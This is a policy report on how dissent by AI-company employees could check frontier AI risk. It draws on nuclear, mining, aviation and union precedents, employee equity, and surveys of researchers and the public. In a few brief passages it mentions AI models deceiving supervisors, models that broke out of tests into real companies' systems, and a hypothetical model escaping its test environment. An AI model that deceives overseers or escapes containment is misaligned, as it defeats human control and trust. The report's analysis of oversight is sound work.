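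The NRC has published yearly counts of its staff's filings, but these don't show how many opinions changed a decision. Retaliation has long been a concern. In 2002, a review panel told the NRC to reduce fear of retaliation and add an appeal stage. In 2018, the agency was still studying reprisals against people who raised concerns, and it drew on that study when it revised the rules in 2023. Those rules forbid reprisals and let employees take complaints to an inspector general or a separate federal office. If fear of retaliation persists at an agency whose purpose is safety, it is likely to be greater at a company with a product to sell.

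However, Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) called for the agency to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". This is a fair concern, since three experts who spend months on one objection are unavailable for other reviews.

Federal law forbids nuclear companies to punish employees for raising safety concerns. Employees can also go straight to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps inspectors at every operating plant. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained for years about how the plant stored its used fuel, a practice the NRC had long tolerated. After his story became public, the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire an outside organisation to oversee how the company treated employees who raised concerns.

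### The rights of miners

American mining law gives workers more power than either of these systems does. Three of miners' rights matter most here, and workers in most other industries have weaker versions of them.

- **Accompanying the inspector.** A miners' representative can go round with the federal inspector and point out what managers would rather not mention. The company must keep paying one representative for this time.
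- **Refusing dangerous work.** A company cannot lawfully punish a miner who reasonably and honestly believes that a task is dangerous. In other industries the danger generally has to be so serious and so immediate that there is no time to get an inspector. The Supreme Court upheld this right in 1980, in a case about two Whirlpool workers who refused to step onto a wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death.
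- **Calling the authority.** A miner with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or an imminent danger can ask for an immediate inspection, and the agency must not tell the company who asked.

An inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected area. The company must then pay the miners it sends home for the rest of their shift. If miners lost wages every time an inspector closed a tunnel, they might stop calling inspectors.

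Unions make these rights easier to use. At mines with a United Mine Workers of America contract, safety committees carry out their own inspections, attend meetings with federal inspectors and follow the company's appeals against penalties. In the union's main contract, employers also agree that the committees can shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases, which comes close to a regulator's power to forbid an activity.

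### Whether unions make mines safer

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) tested whether unions prevent injuries by comparing injury rates at union and non-union mines. It combined federal records on accidents, geology and union status for 2,645 underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010, and controlled for differences such as size, age, productivity, location and past penalties.

Companies do not report every injury, and a non-union miner with a sore back may keep quiet for fear of losing the job. Morantz therefore looked separately at "traumatic" injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, which are hard to hide, and at deaths, which are even harder to hide.

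| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | About 65% lower (likely range 29% to 83%) |
| Traumatic injuries | About 24% lower (likely range 14% to 32%) |
| All reported injuries | About 15% higher |
| Other, less visible injuries | About 35% higher |

Morantz thinks the last two rows, which look bad for unions, mainly reflect more honest reporting. This fits Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with heavily used hotlines had fewer lawsuits. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 in 18 years, 75 of them in union mines.

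The study cannot prove that unions caused the difference. Union miners were older and probably more experienced, and the study could not adjust for this because it had no data on the age of each mine's workforce. Too few mines gained or lost a union to compare the same mines reliably before and after. But most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the true benefit larger than it appears.

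Earlier studies, which covered the 1970s and early 1980s, found no safety benefit from unions, and some linked unions to worse safety. Morantz suggests that the union needed years to train people who could use the rights that Congress gave miners in 1969. The reduction in traumatic injuries was also concentrated in larger mines, perhaps because small ones struggle to keep an active safety committee. If Morantz is right about the delay, a new law giving AI employees similar rights might achieve little in its first few years.

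### How unions affect inspections and penalties

According to Morantz's summary, the economist David Weil used data from the early 1980s and found that union mines were inspected more often and for longer than non-union mines. Inspectors at union mines also cited more violations per visit, gave the company less time to fix them and imposed higher penalties. Union mines were less successful at getting those penalties reduced on appeal.

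*Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991) examined the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other American workplaces. Unionised workplaces were more likely to receive inspections and to enforce the agency's standards, according to a government summary of the paper.

Sojourner and Yang (2022) found that union election victories led to more inspections, more violations cited and higher penalties. A union representative was also present at a larger share of inspections. Because unions may form at worse workplaces, which deserve more inspections, they compared workplaces where a union had barely won a recognition election with those where it had barely lost. A few votes either way are close to chance, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Sojourner and Yang explain that unions teach workers their rights and that unionised workers may be more willing to report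 hazards and request inspections.

In all these studies, employees make inspections more likely and more thorough, but the agency issues the citations and fines. Equitable Growth (2022), a research organisation, draws the same conclusion from the wider research, finding that unions increase compliance with workplace protections but do not remove the need for them. This report therefore classes unions as a complement to regulation.

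### Enforced self-regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a general theory of such arrangements in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They worried that government rules are often too crude for complicated businesses and soon go out of date, but that companies left to regulate themselves will cheat. They proposed enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite had first suggested in 1982. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. Breaking the approved rules is against the law. The company's compliance staff monitor the business, and the agency checks that those staff are independent and competent.

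The cleverest part lets managers overrule their own compliance staff, but requires the head of compliance to report it to the agency and makes it an offence not to. Telling the regulator about a disagreement with the boss therefore becomes part of the employee's job rather than an act of bravery or disloyalty.

Boeing's authorised representatives had no such duty, and in several cases they reported concerns only to their managers. Ayres and Braithwaite also expected regulators to grow too friendly with the companies they oversee, as the FAA did with Boeing. They proposed giving a third party, such as a union or a public interest group, the same information as the regulator and the right to take legal action itself. The miners' representative who accompanies the inspector partly fills this role.

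The theory has its own difficulties. An agency needs a lot of expertise to judge hundreds of different rulebooks, and companies will try to write rules they can easily meet. The head of compliance still depends on the company for a salary.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

| Condition | Coal mines | Aircraft | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority that can act on an employee's report | Can close all or part of a mine | Can refuse a certificate or ground an aircraft | State officials can investigate and sue, but cannot forbid a release for being dangerous |
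| Written standards | Detailed federal rules | Detailed federal rules, with gaps for new technology | Mostly written by each company |
| A legal role for employees in inspections | Accompany inspectors and request visits | Make findings for the FAA | None |
| Who faces the danger | Mainly the miners | Passengers and crew | Mainly the public |

Frontier AI partly meets the first two conditions. California requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This is a partial form of enforced self-regulation, in which the company writes the rules and the law makes them binding, but California has no agency that can reject a weak framework.

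Better standards for AI will be hard to write. A mine inspector can measure the methane in a tunnel and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model would deceive its supervisors. Even with aviation's far more mature standards, regulators missed the flaws in MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

A law can do least about the last condition, that employees have a personal stake in reporting danger. A miner who reports bad ventilation may save his own life that day. AI researchers who expect a disaster would suffer no more from it than anyone else, and many own shares in their company, so they have less reason than miners to complain and more to lose if they do. A legal duty to report could partly make up for this, because it doesn't depend on employees being unusually brave.

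Delegated inspection might suit AI for the same reason it suited aviation. Governments have few people who can test a frontier model, while AI companies have many. Suppose a law made a company's engineers authorised inspectors, and one of them considered a planned release reckless. Under the rules that governed Boeing before 2020, she could record her finding, but her managers could pressure her and she would have no duty to tell anyone outside the company. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, if managers overruled her, the company's head of compliance would have to tell the regulator.

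The regulator would then need the power to act on her finding before the release, and staff who could understand it. The FAA had the power, but it did not fully understand how MCAS worked until January 2019, nearly two years after it certified the aircraft and three months after the first crash.

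## Whom employees speak for

Someone could accept that dissent sometimes works and still object that AI companies' staff are the wrong people to oversee AI on everyone else's behalf. Even when engineers are right to block a release or a military contract, they act without the kind of authority that elected lawmakers give an inspector to close a mine.

### What staff own

The most obvious problem is employees' financial stake in their company. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion in other forms of equity (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At that day's closing price of $97.17, these holdings were worth over $270 billion. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*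 (Compton, 2026) gives a lower total of $232 billion. By one outside estimate, nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires, and up to 2,800 of them had more than $10 million.

If a public warning from the safety team cut the share price by 10%, employees would together lose about $27 billion, and a researcher with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million. The US Food and Drug Administration generally forbids its staff to own shares in drug companies, because much smaller sums might affect their judgment.

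OpenAI's staff have similar interests. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026). The average seller received about $11 million. OpenAI makes employees wait two years before they can sell, and its valuation rose from $500 billion at the time of the sale to $852 billion the following spring, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Anthropic's employees seem to have expected a similar rise. In early 2026 they sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy because they were keeping shares for the stock market listing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*.

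Equity doesn't always discourage dissent. Somebody who has already sold $11 million of shares can easily afford to resign, and Jacob Coxon's warning was more credible because he gave up his Anthropic equity. The effect also depends on what employees are objecting to. A $200 million Pentagon contract is less than 0.02% of the $1.27 trillion that Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day of trading, so opposing one costs employees very little unless the government retaliates. A year-long pause in training could cost them a fortune, so equity should make them slower to call for a pause than to object to a customer. Outsiders should therefore take a warning seriously when it goes against employees' financial interests, and should not be reassured when employees stay quiet.

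### Who works on AI

Companies choose their employees, and people tend to apply to companies whose plans they like, so the workforce may see AI quite differently from everyone else. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent comparison. It analyses 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in the summer of 2024 to nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and compares some of the answers with earlier surveys of the British public.

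| View | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Less than 1% | 36% |

The two groups agreed much more about specific harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest. Two-thirds of the researchers thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects.

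The survey is only a rough guide to AI companies, since 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Researchers at companies were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The sample was also 81% male, which may have affected the priorities recorded, because women were about twice as likely as men to name bias as their biggest worry.

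Safety researchers at the leading companies may not be typical even of AI researchers. In a survey of AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their main worry, whereas it was central to the warnings from Coxon and his colleagues at Anthropic. More researchers may share that concern now, because the survey took place two years before AI models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. Even so, a letter from a safety team doesn't necessarily reflect the view of the whole field.

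Employees of AI companies can be unrepresentative of the public and still ask for something popular. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, and 42% expected a negative one. Employees who ask for more caution are therefore probably closer to public opinion than their managers are, although the public did not elect them to represent it.

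### Disagreement over military work

A petition shows how many people signed it, but not what their colleagues think. In a 2020 survey of AI professionals, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that 38% felt positive about working with the military, 39% neutral and 24% negative. At a company of 1,000 people with the same views, about 240 might sign a letter against a defence contract and 380 one in favour. Few people responded, so these percentages are rough. The biggest attraction of military work was the chance to do advanced research on hard problems, though some respondents mentioned patriotism, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense — with caveats* (2020).

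AI researchers' opinions of military work depend heavily on what the work is for. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They had relatively little trust in national militaries, whereas the American public rated the US military among the most trustworthy institutions. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected less to other military work, especially logistics.

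The public makes a similar distinction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, on how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Respondents generally accepted most of them, including identifying targets for future air strikes. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing such weapons, rising to 53% if other countries built them first.

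Whether protesting employees reflect public opinion depends on what they ask for. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is close to what most people seem to want. The April 2026 letter to Sundar Pichai went well beyond that by asking Google to refuse all classified work.

Americans seem willing to let companies set some limits. On 25 February 2026, the day before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the pollster Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that only 29% said companies must give the military full access to their technology. More respondents thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach (47%) than thought it necessary for national security (29%). Two weeks later, nearly half of registered voters sided with Anthropic over Pete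 Hegseth in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). But these polls asked about companies, not their employees, and someone might want Anthropic's management to be able to refuse a contract without wanting Google's engineers to overrule their own management.

### The case for leaving military use to elected governments

Who should decide is a separate question from what polls show. Democracies leave decisions about military force to officials whom voters can remove and whom courts and legislatures can restrain. If a few thousand engineers can withhold a technology that the armed forces need, they gain some control over those decisions without standing for election, and they don't have to answer to anyone if soldiers or civilians die for lack of it.

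People with very different politics would also have a private veto. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He may have been right to fear escalation, but Ukraine's elected government thought the attack was its own decision. Anyone who objects to Musk having that power but would give it to Google's staff needs a reason other than agreeing with the staff.

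This argument is strong when a legislature has made the decision, but weaker for the contract terms of 2026. Congress had passed almost nothing about how the military may use AI, so "any lawful use" included many uses that elected representatives had never considered. Voters also can't easily judge uses that the government keeps secret. Engineers would have much more reason to defer to a law Congress passed after an open debate than to a clause one department wrote.

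Employees can also reply that refusing to build something is different from governing other people. A researcher who won't work on targeting software leaves the government free to hire someone else or build the software itself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that in February 2026, two coalitions that included workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their own companies to turn down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, without seeking control over the Pentagon itself.

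The reply that engineers are only making a personal choice works well for one person, or even one company, but it gets weaker as the refusal spreads. If the staff of every capable supplier refuse, the government can't get the system, and their refusal has the same effect as a ban. This is awkward for dissenters who want to stop the work, because a refusal at one company, as with Project Maven, doesn't stop it.

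### Knowledge and its limits

The best argument for listening to employees is that they can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. An opinion article in IPS Journal, first published in The New York Times, also makes this argument. Officials often depend on the companies for information. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which reports on a survey about AI and national security, quotes a complaint that policymakers have "no independent capacity for evaluation".

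Governments may not want to restrain AI companies even when they understand the risks. Reis argues that states often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them, because the companies' technology adds to national power. The Pentagon has this incentive too, since it both buys AI and decides how its forces use it. A regulator that depends on the companies it oversees could easily be less independent than an engineer who is ready to quit.

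Employees' knowledge gives them authority on how risky a model is, but not on whether the public should accept the risk. Suppose a tester finds that a new model escapes from its test environment in three of every 100 attempts. She is the right person to report that number and explain what could go wrong. But her opinion on whether the risk is worth taking in return for, say, faster medical research should count for no more than a nurse's or a bus driver's. Employees' letters often present a judgment about acceptable risk as if it followed from technical expertise.

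Silencing employees wouldn't make decisions about public risk more democratic. If a tester says nothing, her managers decide how much risk the public bears, and the public didn't elect them either. At Alphabet, two founders hold about half of the shareholders' votes. The fact that nobody elected the staff is therefore a good reason to prefer a law or a public regulator to employees, but a poor reason to prefer executives.

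### Data labellers and content moderators

Most discussion of AI workers' dissent concerns well-paid engineers. Reis, for example, uses "AI workers" to mean researchers and engineers in company and university laboratories, and acknowledges that this excludes data labelers and content moderators. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan include both groups. They call the engineers "designers" and use "trainers" for people who supply data to AI systems, do work the systems can't, or take instructions from the systems.

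Trainers are more likely than designers to be harmed by the systems, so they can more often claim a say for that reason. They may also know exactly what went into a model, because they read or looked at it. But companies can usually replace them cheaply, and many work for contractors or find tasks through online platforms.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, had to create some of their own protections. By 2013 they were using a separate website, Turkopticon, to review the people who offered them work. In 2014, workers and academics agreed on ethical guidelines for researchers who hire through the platform. That year, hundreds of workers also joined an email campaign to Jeff Bezos about low pay and their lack of representation.

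Content moderators in Nairobi reviewed violent and sexual posts on Facebook but worked for an outsourcing company, Sama, whose staff also labelled abusive text for OpenAI. In 2019 Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had been organising his colleagues to demand better pay and conditions. In early 2023 it stopped moderating content for Facebook and laid off the moderators. That May, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union.

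Many of the Nairobi moderators sued Meta, Facebook's owner, which argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In September 2024 an appeal court ruled that the cases could go ahead. After five years, the moderators had won a union vote and the right to a hearing, but they had lost their jobs and still had no say in how Meta or OpenAI used their work.

American law has a similar gap. The IPS Journal article points out that it requires employers to bargain only with their own employees, while the labellers, moderators and engineers behind one AI system may work for many companies. A union of Google's engineers could therefore win its members a say without winning one for contractors, even if the contractors were the first to see a problem.

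### What legitimacy would require

A dissent mechanism presented as acting for the public would need to separate what employees know from what they want. Employees could have broad freedom to report what they find, while a public body decided how much risk is acceptable. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan similarly argue that a dissent channel can't work properly if one company controls it, because the company will put its own goals first. They want outside arbitrators to set and enforce the terms.

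Outsiders would also need to know who is speaking. Employees who sign a warning could disclose roughly how much equity they hold, as financial analysts do when they write about shares they own. A secret ballot of all staff would show how many disagreed or didn't care, which a petition can't. Contractors who label data or test models should be able to vote and report problems on the same terms as engineers.

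The people affected by employees' objections would need a chance to respond. If employees want to stop a medical model because it sometimes gives dangerous advice, patients who have no doctor nearby may see the risk differently, and somebody should have to hear them. If a legislature has openly debated a question and passed a law, employees should not be able to overturn it collectively, though each could still decline the work.

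The petitions at Google met almost none of these conditions, but they didn't have to, because employees who ask their managers to reconsider a contract are only giving their opinion. They would need a mandate if they could stop the contract themselves.
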